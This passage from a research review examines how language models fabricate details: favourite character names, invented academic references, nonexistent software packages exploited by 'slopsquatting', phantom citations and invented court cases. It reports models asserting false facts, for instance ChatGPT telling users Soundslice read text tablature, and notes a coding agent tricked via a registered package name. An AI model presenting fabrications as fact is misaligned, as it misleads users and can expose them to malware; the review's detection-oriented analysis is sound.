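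Anyone who knows which names a model uses most can tell it to avoid them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model its 20 most frequent names and forbade it to use them. The models then repeated other names. Gemma 3 27B named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, produced 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in the US register fell from 52% to 20%.

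Such bans reduce the repetition as well as displacing it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that they displace it and do not remove it, but in their data the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name fell from an average of about 7% to about 1.6%. New default names did appear, but on average they were much less common than the old ones. This is worse for someone trying to detect AI-written text than displacement alone would be, because the new names are both unfamiliar and less frequent.

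Tracing a name to a particular model is harder still. Read found reports of Elara Voss and similar names from every major family of models, and Claude gave that name to 3 of the 100 protagonists in Voss's test. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* gives no precise error rate for such attributions, but it reports Brzozowski's warning that they may soon become less accurate. AI-written pages with these names are now in the web text that companies use to train new models, so a name common in one model's output can become common in another's.

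### Do the same names appear in false answers?

Brzozowski and Chung asked for fictional, made-up or hypothetical people in all their prompts. Voss asked for characters in a novel, and the prompts in the other two experiments were for stories. A model that answers such a request with "Marcus Chen" has done what the user wanted, so the name is no more a fabricated detail than a random number the user asked for.

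The names appear in texts that readers may take as factual. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* describes how that character spread from chatbots to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. Gizmodo mentions a handbook on alternative cancer treatments credited to Elias Thorne. Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work, listed its founder as Elena Vasquez and removed her from its site after 404 Media reported on the company.

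In January 2026 a false news story claimed that Alex Pretti, a nurse whom federal agents shot dead in Minneapolis, had been dismissed by a hospital after complaints from patients' families. It quoted the hospital's executive director, "Dr. Elena Vasquez". The fact-checker Uliana Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced the story to a spam operation in Vietnam that uses AI to write fake articles. Pretti worked at a different hospital, which had not dismissed him, and the story also got his age wrong. This is the closest case to a model using a favourite name in a false factual claim, but nobody outside the operation knows what the prompt was. If someone asked a model to write a damaging story and make up the quotations, the director is another example of a character invented on request.

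Brzozowski found the Pretti story by searching for the favourite names, so it cannot show how common those names are among false experts. Cases found in other ways are better evidence. In June 2026 the digital-rights group EFF complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted several nonexistent EFF experts: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF contacted the site, it quoted a fictitious executive director, Jared Cohen. EFF noticed these people because they supposedly worked for EFF, not because of their names. Only Sarah Chen is on Brzozowski and Chung's list of favourites, though Emma Rodriguez has the same surname as Claude's earlier default.

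Reporters checking a newspaper supplement that included AI-generated material found another false expert. According to PEN America, one article quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist called Catherine Furst, who does not appear in the university's directory. Her name is not a known default either, so a list of models' favourite names would have exactly matched only one of the seven names. The sample is tiny, and EFF could not say whether a model or a person made up its experts.

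A list of invented names would also miss false statements attributed to real people. In an earlier post, EFF cites an Associated Press report about a Wyoming newspaper reporter who filed at least seven stories with AI-generated quotations from six people.

Models' favourite names in fiction may not carry over to factual answers. The random numbers models pick are a poor guide to the statistics they invent, and a factual question usually contains clues that a request for a fictional scientist lacks. In Voss's test, just mentioning York changed the names from Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen to Eleanor Hartley and Thomas Hargreaves. A model asked who surveyed the lichens of a Scottish island in the 1970s might also have a default name specific to Scotland, botanists or that decade, and no published list would include it.

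In a direct test, researchers would ask models to name experts on several hundred obscure subjects, without inviting them to make anyone up. They would then check which of the experts exist, and compare the invented names with the names the model uses most often in fiction and with those of real experts on the same subjects. False references are closer to this test than fiction is, because a user who asks for sources usually wants real ones and the model has to supply authors' names.

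## Audits of fabricated references

When language models invent references, they often credit prominent researchers, but in unusual combinations. A model may attribute a paper to three well-known people who did not write it, or give the right first author and the wrong coauthors. The best evidence of drift in references comes from a study of published papers, but its method cannot show which references are fabricated.

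### Counting fabrications without identifying them

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The team searched two large databases for each reference's title and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove websites and other non-academic sources and correct titles that software had misread. This left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched for these on Google Scholar.

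Some real references still had no match, for example because they came from obscure journals. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as the normal rate of failed matches and used the excess to estimate fabrication. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 fabricated references from 2025.

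Epidemiologists similarly estimate how many people a heat wave killed by comparing deaths with those in a normal summer, without knowing which people would have survived in cooler weather. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before chatbots and 1.5% have none now. Of 10,000 new references, 150 would have no match and about 50 of those would be fabricated, but the calculation does not identify which 50.

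The estimate depends on the normal failure rate staying the same. If authors began to cite more obscure sources, or databases took longer to add new papers, some of the excess would be real references. But the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the team's explanation.

The method also misses some fabrications. It checks only whether a title exists, so a real title with invented authors counts as real. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, even when the search finds no record of the work. A fabricated reference that appears in many papers could therefore pass as real. This is a particular problem for studying defaults, because the references that models invent most often are the most likely to be missing from the data.

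Another group, led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University, tried to flag fabricated references one by one, checking about 125 million references in nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers, and published the results in *The Lancet*. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Lin Zichen's interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), gives a rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026.

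Zhao and colleagues' estimate is more than 20 times the *Lancet* figure. The PubMed Central papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* count is likely too low, which probably explains part of the gap. Practical Neurology reports that the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, and that it tested how many of the flagged references were fabricated but not how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues' excess may also include some real references that the databases lack.

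Even by the higher estimate, fabrications make up a small share of published references, and they are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader checking a suspicious paper will therefore usually have to look for one or two fabrications among dozens of real references.

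### Prominent authors in unusual teams

Zhao and colleagues also examined which authors the fabricated references name. They could not tell which unmatched references were fabricated, so they gave each one a probability of having been fabricated, based on how far the unmatched rate had risen by that date. They then estimated how the fabricated references differed from real ones.

Suppose the authors named in ordinary unmatched references have published 20 papers on average. In a later month, half of the unmatched references are fabricated, and the average for all of them is 30. The authors named in the fabricated ones must then average 40, provided those in the ordinary ones still average 20. They might not, for instance if papers now cite a different kind of obscure source.

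This part of the study covered only references in arXiv papers. The team matched the author names in those references to profiles of real researchers, and accepted a match only if the researcher's work was close in subject to the citing paper. The matched researchers named in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field.

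This is evidence of drift toward prominent people. A wrong birthplace can be compared with the true one, but an invented paper has no true authors, so the comparison has to be with other papers' authors. The result applies only to names that matched a profile, and authors in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match one than those in real references. Models therefore seem to produce both more prominent researchers and more people who do not exist. As with invented film directors, the unmatched names might still be common ones, but Zhao and colleagues do not report whether they are.

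Common names could also exaggerate how much fabricated references favor prominent authors. Many researchers are called Wei Zhang, and a database may combine several of them into one author who appears very productive. An invented Wei Zhang would then have a good chance of matching that profile. Checking that the author's field fits the subject of the reference reduces this problem, but several people with the same name may work in the same field.

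Fabricated references also listed smaller teams than real references did, and the order of the names followed academic custom less closely. In many fields, a junior researcher who did most of the work comes first and the senior researcher who runs the laboratory comes last. The share of references in which the last author was more established than the first was 12 percentage points lower among fabricated references than among real ones. A model may be better at choosing names that belong to a field than at reproducing how those people work together.

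A prominent author's name is weak evidence that a particular reference is fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 0.39% of arXiv references in August 2025 were fabricated. If prominent authors were twice as common in fabricated references as in real ones, a reference with a prominent author would still have only about a 0.8% chance of being fabricated.

Prominence may be even less useful within a suspicious paper. The team found that papers with unmatched references also favoured productive and highly cited authors in their real references, compared with similar papers. The writers may have taken many of those real references from a model too. If so, prominent names would be evidence that a model helped to compile the list, but would do little to identify the false references.

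### Familiar parts in false combinations

Studies that check references by hand show more clearly how the parts of a fabricated reference fit together. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) started with 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. Automatic checks and manual screening reduced these to 464 candidates, and further searches confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026.

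Thirteen of the 30 references seemed entirely invented. The other 17 had real titles but false details, including at least some false authors in every case. One has the correct title, conference and identifier of a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but lists David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox as its authors. All three are prominent in the field, but they did not write the paper and published nothing together that year. A reader could confirm that the title, the conference and each of the three people exist without discovering that the reference is false.

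The 17 mixed references may not show how common such mixtures are, because the search was particularly likely to find them. Nearly half of the 464 candidates were listed because their titles matched a real paper but their authors did not.

An unusual group of co-authors is only weak evidence of fabrication, since researchers often work with new people. Searching for the title and comparing the authors settles the question much faster than judging whether the three would plausibly write together.

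Wholly invented references can have familiar parts too. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Samar Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classed 66 of them as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One of the total fabrications credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article in a real engineering journal. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found another invented reference, credited to Alex Brown and James Wilson, in a NeurIPS paper.

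These names are typical in a different way from those in the computing education example. John Smith is a common name in English, while Armando Fox is well known to people who study computing education. A detector would have to look for both common names and famous researchers to catch both. The two NeurIPS references are striking examples, not a random sample, so they do not show how often models use such generic names.

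Topaz described a more extreme case to Lin. In a cancer journal's 2025 paper on a narrow surgical subject, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the subject and named real experts, and most were dated 2023 or 2024. They would look convincing because readers would expect these details in good references on a current topic.

Some false references have an ordinary human or technical source. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper on AugMix, a machine-learning method, in 16 papers. The citation button on the conference website OpenReview gave that title, which may explain the repeated error. Ansari found that one supposedly invented NeurIPS reference had already appeared in an early version of another paper. A model could have learned the mistake from that version and copied it rather than guessed.

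### Why the newest references are most often false

Published papers contain only the fabricated references that authors and reviewers missed. Xu and colleagues studied unchecked output by asking 13 language models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models gave 331,809 usable references, and 50.3% of the titles did not closely match any real work. The share of unmatched titles ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

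The prompt probably increased these rates. It required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out an empty list, so a model that could produce only six suitable papers had to invent the rest to follow the instructions. The labels seem reliable. The researchers checked 400 references that their software had labeled invalid and agreed with 392 of the labels.

The share of references that were invalid rose with their date, from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Xu and colleagues conclude that models tend to invent recent references. But each percentage is a rate within a single year, so a high rate for 2025 does not mean that most invented references are dated 2025. The counts in the following example are made up, but the rates for 2000 and 2025 are close to the reported ones.

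| Date on the reference | References given | Invalid references | Invalid share for that year | Share of all invalid references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 28 | 28% | 5% |
| 2018 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 82% |
| 2025 | 80 | 79 | 99% | 13% |

In this example, nearly every reference dated 2025 is false, but the typical invented date is 2018. All 13 models were released between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data included little or nothing from 2025. That alone can explain the high rate of false references for that year.

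Xu and colleagues also fitted a rising curve to the number of invalid references for each year, which suggests that invented dates tend to be recent. But the number of real papers has also grown. Showing drift would require comparing the invented dates with the dates of real papers on the same subjects.

However, the fabrication rate for each year is more useful for exposing fabrications. In this benchmark, a reference dated 2025 was almost certain to be false. This sign depends on when a model's training data end, not on whether 2025 is a typical year, and it would weaken for models with more recent data. Readers also cannot apply it directly to published papers, because the human authors may have added recent references themselves.

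### When a "hallucinated" reference is real

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 references, and Naser reported error rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But most of the references counted as errors probably refer to real papers.

Naser's software compared each reference with records in three databases and gave the best match a score:

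score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference scoring at least 80 counted as real, and anything lower as hallucinated. If a model gave the right authors and year but its title had a similarity of 0.5, the reference would score 30 + 20 + 20 = 70. The software would classify it as hallucinated, although a reader could probably find the paper easily.

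Naser divided the "hallucinated" references into four groups by score. The last column shows how the shares change without the top group.

| Naser's label | Score | Share of "hallucinated" references | Share without the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3% | – |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31% | 74% |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Fabrication | Below 30 | 6.0% | 14% |

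To check the labels, Naser had a language model with web search look up 75 references from the top group, and it classified 71 as real. If the whole group counts as real, the models' error rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate falls from about 42% to 17%. Kimi K2.5 also drops from sixth place to tenth in the ranking, and GPT-5-nano from second to fifth.

Naser concludes from the four groups that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones. This does not follow from the scores, even with the top group set aside. The databases contain so many titles that an invented title made of standard phrases may share half its words with some unrelated paper. The shared words earn 30 points and a matching year adds 20, which is enough to class the reference as a "near miss" even though the model was not distorting any particular paper.

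The score can also miss fabrication. A correct title and year earn 80 points even if every author is wrong, so the reference that credited Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox would count as real. This helps explain why only 6% of Naser's errors were outright fabrications, compared with 66% of Ansari's NeurIPS references and 13 of the 30 that Denny and colleagues found. The studies define fabrication differently and start with different sets of suspicious references.

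Naser reports an overall error rate of only about 42%, which is hard to reconcile with the rates of 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for influential older ones. The overall rate may include a separate task in which models chose papers from a supplied list and had little opportunity to invent any. If so, freely recalled references are less reliable than the headline rates suggest, even though the strict threshold makes all the rates too high.

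References in the "hallucinated" class were slightly newer than the others (10.5 years old on average, versus 11.7) and listed fewer authors (1.8 versus 2.1). Naser also used features like these to train a classifier. The shorter author lists agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding about smaller teams, but the evidence is partly circular, because if a model leaves authors out of a real reference, the author overlap can fall, making the reference more likely to be classed as "hallucinated".

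### Famous papers are more likely to be right

The real papers that Naser's models cited had been cited a median of 359 to more than 1,100 times, depending on the model, while typical papers in these fields had between 50 and 100 citations. Naser describes this as a bias toward work that is already prominent. Some of these papers may have come from the supplied lists, in which case the figures partly reflect Naser's choice of candidates.

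This popularity describes the references that passed the check, so it is not evidence that fabricated references are typical. But it fits other evidence that models remember famous papers better. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.75 between the accuracy of a generated reference and the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Accuracy began to improve markedly at about 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a study of GPT-4.1 and computer science papers, puts the threshold for almost word-for-word recall at about 1,000 citations.

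If a model names a paper with thousands of citations, the title is probably real. A scientist with thousands of citations is probably real too, but may have had nothing to do with the paper, so a famous author can be a sign that the reference is fabricated. A detector that combined both kinds of fame into one "typicality" score could cancel out some of its own evidence.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* found that model-generated volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. A wrong page number therefore does not show that a model invented the paper.

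### Right paper, wrong coauthors

Author names are also the weak point of the generated references in a large biomedical study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026). Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked models to supply it. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and worked without web search.

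Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers could not find in any of four databases. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. The five models released in 2026 did better than the whole group, but still fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses on average.

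These rates may not apply to ordinary requests. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was already fabricated in the published paper. Some of those passages may make claims that no real paper supports, which would make a correct answer harder to find. The other 19 originally cited real papers, but Topaz and colleagues do not report a separate fabrication rate for them.

In 30.9% of responses, the model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers almost equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus gave the right authors for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for only 28.7%.

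The incorrect author lists would be well suited to measuring drift because the false names can be compared with the true ones, which isn't possible for an invented paper. Researchers could test whether the false names are more common or belong to more prominent people. The study includes about 3,600 such lists, but Topaz and colleagues report only that the names were wrong, not how typical they were.

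The study also suggests that models seldom invent the same reference twice. For the 50 passages that had contained a published fabrication, the models' new titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure compares sequences of characters, so even unrelated titles can score well above zero. The identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. A list of fabricated references from published papers would therefore catch few new ones. This agrees with findings by Naser and by Xu and colleagues that invented references seldom recur across repeated requests. A new reference may still contain familiar names and phrases.

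## Invented software packages and other fabrications that recur

Models often invent the same software package more than once, though they seldom do this with references. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it usually names the packages the program needs, and some of them do not exist.

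An invented package name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else. But anyone can upload a package under an unclaimed name. If a model gives many users the same invented name, an attacker can register it with malicious code and wait for people to install it. A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker, so the risk depends on repetition. This attack is known as "slopsquatting", a term that Nesbitt (2025) traces to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025.

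### How often the same name comes back

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Only 7% of the output contained an installation command, so the team also asked each model which packages were needed. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them were in neither the Python nor the JavaScript package registry. The share of nonexistent packages averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

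The team then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. If every name had a 50% chance of returning on each repeat, it would come back all ten times for only about one prompt in 1,000. The models must therefore have had a very strong default for some prompts and none for others. Programmers who repeated the question to check a name would often have been falsely reassured, as with self-consistent errors in question answering.

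Random sampling is not the main cause of these invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on Python tasks. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the packages they named did not exist. When the models always chose the most likely token, 19.3% still did not exist.

### A repeated name can be an unusual one

Most invented names don't fit the explanation that a model repeats a name so reliably because it was common in the training text. In Spracklen and colleagues' data, 81% of the different invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Models learn from much of the same public text, and several of these belonged to the same family, so a name that was common in that text should have come from more than one. Only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names had belonged to packages that PyPI once carried,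 so deleted packages explain almost none of them either. A larger group, 8.7%, were the names of real JavaScript packages that the models had offered for Python.

The 81% counts each name once, however often it occurred, so the most frequent inventions could still be shared more widely.

Spracklen and colleagues also counted how many characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, and 48.6% were at least six away, so most were not simple misspellings. But a name can be many edits from any real one and still have familiar parts. One invented npm package, react-codeshift, combines the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, but is six edits from the first and five from the second. Similarly, fabricated references often attach real authors to a paper they did not write.

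Well-known packages are more likely to be real. Real packages appeared across many models far more often than invented ones did, and models that used a smaller set of packages tended to invent fewer. A detector that treated common names as suspicious would therefore mostly flag real packages. An invented name may be typical of one model's answers to one prompt but rare by every other baseline.

### Names that five newer models share

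Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models in the earlier study. The test did not cover coding agents that can look up a package before using it, and these might do better.

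Each model answered each prompt once, so the results show how far models agree with one another, but not how often one model repeats itself. All five models produced 104 of the 2,282 different invented names. Those 104 names, fewer than 5% of the total, account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times (42%) that a model named a nonexistent package. A short list of names could therefore catch a large share of the inventions. The 42% is somewhat too high as an estimate of that share, because it comes from the same answers that supplied the list, and new prompts would bring out other names.

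Just over half of the 104 names are one edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov had earlier counted names within two edits, but dropped that measure because it matched 81 of the 104 and was not very informative. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, so many short names are close to a registered one by chance.

These shared names may well come from training text. Churilov suggests that tutorials sometimes refer to a package by an informal name, or by the name of a module inside it, and that several companies' models learn the same mistake. Alternatively, models may extend a naming convention to packages that do not follow it. Nobody has traced the names to particular texts, so their recurrence shows that the models share a default but not where it came from.

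Even deciding which names are invented is difficult. Churilov first reported 127 shared names, but 26 of them came from correct code, because the name that loads a Python package into a program can differ from the name that installs it. Removing such cases and checking the live registries lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

### Evidence of abuse

Attackers have seldom been caught using package names invented by models. Churilov checked the registries again in November 2026 and found that 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered in about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. The others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names.

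Churilov's list of shared names had accidentally been public for most of that time, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Nobody had registered any of 87 published names, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names had been registered. The test was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the test. These names are dangerous if someone registers them again, but they don't show that the original attackers got them from a model. Impostor packages with names close to real ones predate AI-written code by more than a decade. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, linked nearly 800 malicious npm packages that appeared within 48 hours to AI hallucinations, but the same doubt applies because plausible names are useful to any impostor. Another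 malicious package, unused-imports, is an AI suggestion according to the blog dsebastien, while DZone describes it as a trap for developers who confuse it with the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and both accounts could be right.

Harmless tests show that people and programs do install such packages. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, registered an empty package called huggingface-cli after models kept recommending it, and dsebastien reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those users may have made the mistake without a model, because huggingface-cli was also the name of a real command that came with a differently named package.

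A fabricated name can also recur through copying, as react-codeshift did. According to the security company Aikido, the name probably began in a set of instructions that someone had an AI write for coding agents. By the time Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen found it, copies of the instructions had spread it to 237 code repositories, and one copy had been translated into Japanese. All 237 appearances may therefore trace back to a single invention. After Eriksen registered the name, it still received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

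An agent can also install a package with an unclaimed name because a company's own documentation lists it, so the weakness doesn't depend on a model inventing the name. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, researchers got a Fortune 500 company's coding agent to contact their server by registering such a name.

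### Why it is not enough that a package exists

Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't stop these attacks, because an attack can succeed only if there is a real package under the invented name. Six months after Churilov's test, the check would still have caught about 99% of the invented names, but those names had no package that could infect anyone.

A model can also recommend a real package that does the wrong job. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of models' inventions, and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the one that reads PDFs is called tabula-py.

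Researchers face the same problem when they use a registry to check whether packages are real. Spracklen and colleagues counted any name on their January 2024 lists as real, so their rates of invented names would be too low if attackers had already registered some of them. Developers who train a model to avoid names missing from a registry could also teach it that an attacker's package is valid. Churilov dealt with this by comparing each package's creation date with when the model named it, and still counted a package as an invention if it was created afterwards.

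Users can check a package's publisher, age and number of users. None of these is enough alone. For example, tabula is old, and a new package may be good. Spracklen and colleagues suggest a list of well-known packages as a stronger filter than checking whether a package exists, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

Because models repeat invented names, defenders can also put common programming questions to several models, collect the names that don't exist and block them before anyone registers them. PyPI's existing list of prohibited names, together with its naming rules, left only 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names that Churilov disclosed open to registration. Nesbitt describes another source, the registries' logs of failed requests, which could show which nonexistent packages people are trying to install. Both kinds of list would also be useful to attackers, so Churilov and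 Spracklen's team limit access to theirs. The lists would miss names that a model invents only once, but attackers have little use for those.

Other defences try to stop the model from inventing names in the first place:

| Method | Models tested | Invented packages before | Invented packages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding relevant real packages to the prompt | Eight models, 2026 | 24.7% | 11.5% |
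| Fine-tuning on answers without inventions | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% |
| Asking the model whether each package is valid, then retrying | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 13.0% |

Fine-tuning cut the share of programming problems that the DeepSeek model solved from 51.4% to 25.3%. The last method works because a model can sometimes reject a name it has just supplied. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested distinguished their own invented names from real ones more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid, and the method barely helped it.

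*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system that responds to a suspicious package by asking the model again at a higher temperature, and eventually by switching to another model. A higher temperature may stop the model from repeating a default name, but Spracklen and colleagues found that it also produces more invented names, especially above 1. Switching models looks more promising, since most invented names were not shared between models.

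### A paper that nobody wrote

The best-documented recurring reference is to "Education governance and datafication", a paper that does not exist. Williamson (2026) reports in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he found it in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. The manuscript credited him as the sole author and dated the paper to 2021. Online he found the same title with a different journal, the year 2022 and a second author, Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson works on all three subjects in the title and has written with Piattoeva, so the title and both authors are plausible.

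When Tay looked into the phantom paper in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, it had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a work found only in other papers' reference lists, and the entry then collects citations like any other. The audit by Zhao and colleagues relied partly on Google Scholar, so it could have counted this paper as real. Tay also asked a free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, and got the answer that it existed, with a pointer to a web page that cited it.

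Models may not have started this, because some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay suspects ordinary human errors, though the dates may be unreliable.

Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a later study of 137 papers that cite versions of the phantom reference. Nearly 30% of cases were duplicates. The journals and years differ between versions, which suggests that the reference was invented more than once, because someone copying it would normally keep the details. Exact duplicates could come from copying or from models strongly favouring the same details. In the same study, an AI wrote ten essays on related subjects, and one of its invented references exactly matched the most common version. A model with web access could have found the phantom reference online, so the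 match doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Invented court cases

There is much less evidence that models repeat invented court cases. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal model with a reward that encouraged citations, then examined its answers to 84 test questions. Of the 12 case names they found, five were "Boxx v. Long" and the other seven appeared once each, some of them resembling landmark cases. But the software kept only one word for each party, so some names may be fragments of real ones, and the researchers warn that each needs checking. Results from one small experimental model also can't establish what ordinary chatbots do.

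Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions that deal with AI fabrications. In one Canadian trademark dispute, the invented case set Hennes & Mauritz, the company behind H&M, against M & S Meat Shops. This puts a familiar name in a false combination, but one example can't show how often models use it. The database can't easily supply a count, because rulings don't always name the fabricated cases. In *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, for instance, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 without naming the fabricated one. It is therefore unknown whether different lawyers receive the same invented cases.

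Invented cases can become harder to detect once a real ruling quotes them, because a search for the case name then turns up a real legal document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that the legal database Lexis is adding warnings to decisions that contain unverifiable citations.

### A false claim that became true

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, co-founder Adrian Holovaty (2025) describes odd uploads he noticed in the site's error logs that year. Users were submitting screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained guitar tablature typed as plain text. Soundslice could not read this notation, but ChatGPT had been telling people that it could.

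According to PC Gamer, Holovaty estimated that about 5 to 10 images arrived each day for a month or two, or between 150 and 600 in total. More people than that must have received the false answer, since not all of them would have uploaded a screenshot. The uploads show that the claim recurred in ordinary use, but nobody recorded the users' questions, so it is unclear how reliably any one question produced it.

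The company decided to build the feature, so the answer ChatGPT had fabricated for the first users would later have passed a fact-check.

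## Tests of typicality as a sign of fabrication

Common values are common partly because they are often true, so a typical value is not suspicious in itself. It is evidence of fabrication only if it occurs more often among false details than among true ones. The ratio of those two frequencies determines how far the odds should move:

odds that a detail is false = odds before seeing its value × (the value's frequency among false details ÷ its frequency among true details)

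In the example of the botanists with unknown birthplaces, this ratio can be above or below 1. If a model knows none of the birthplaces and samples cities in proportion to their frequency, city A makes up 24% of its wrong answers but 67% of its right ones, a ratio of 0.36. The most typical answer is then also the most likely to be right.

Now suppose the model has learned the birthplaces of 50 out of 100 botanists and answers "city A" for the other 50, getting 15 right and 35 wrong. City A is also the correct answer for 15 of the botanists whose birthplaces it has learned. City A then makes up all of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones (30 of 65), a ratio of about 2.2. An answer of "city A" is wrong 54% of the time, compared with 35% for all answers. Typicality can therefore help expose fabrication when a model's guesses concentrate on one value and it has learned many of the answers,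 but a detector needs examples of both true and false details to learn whether typical values point to true or false details.

### Scoring the text of a reference

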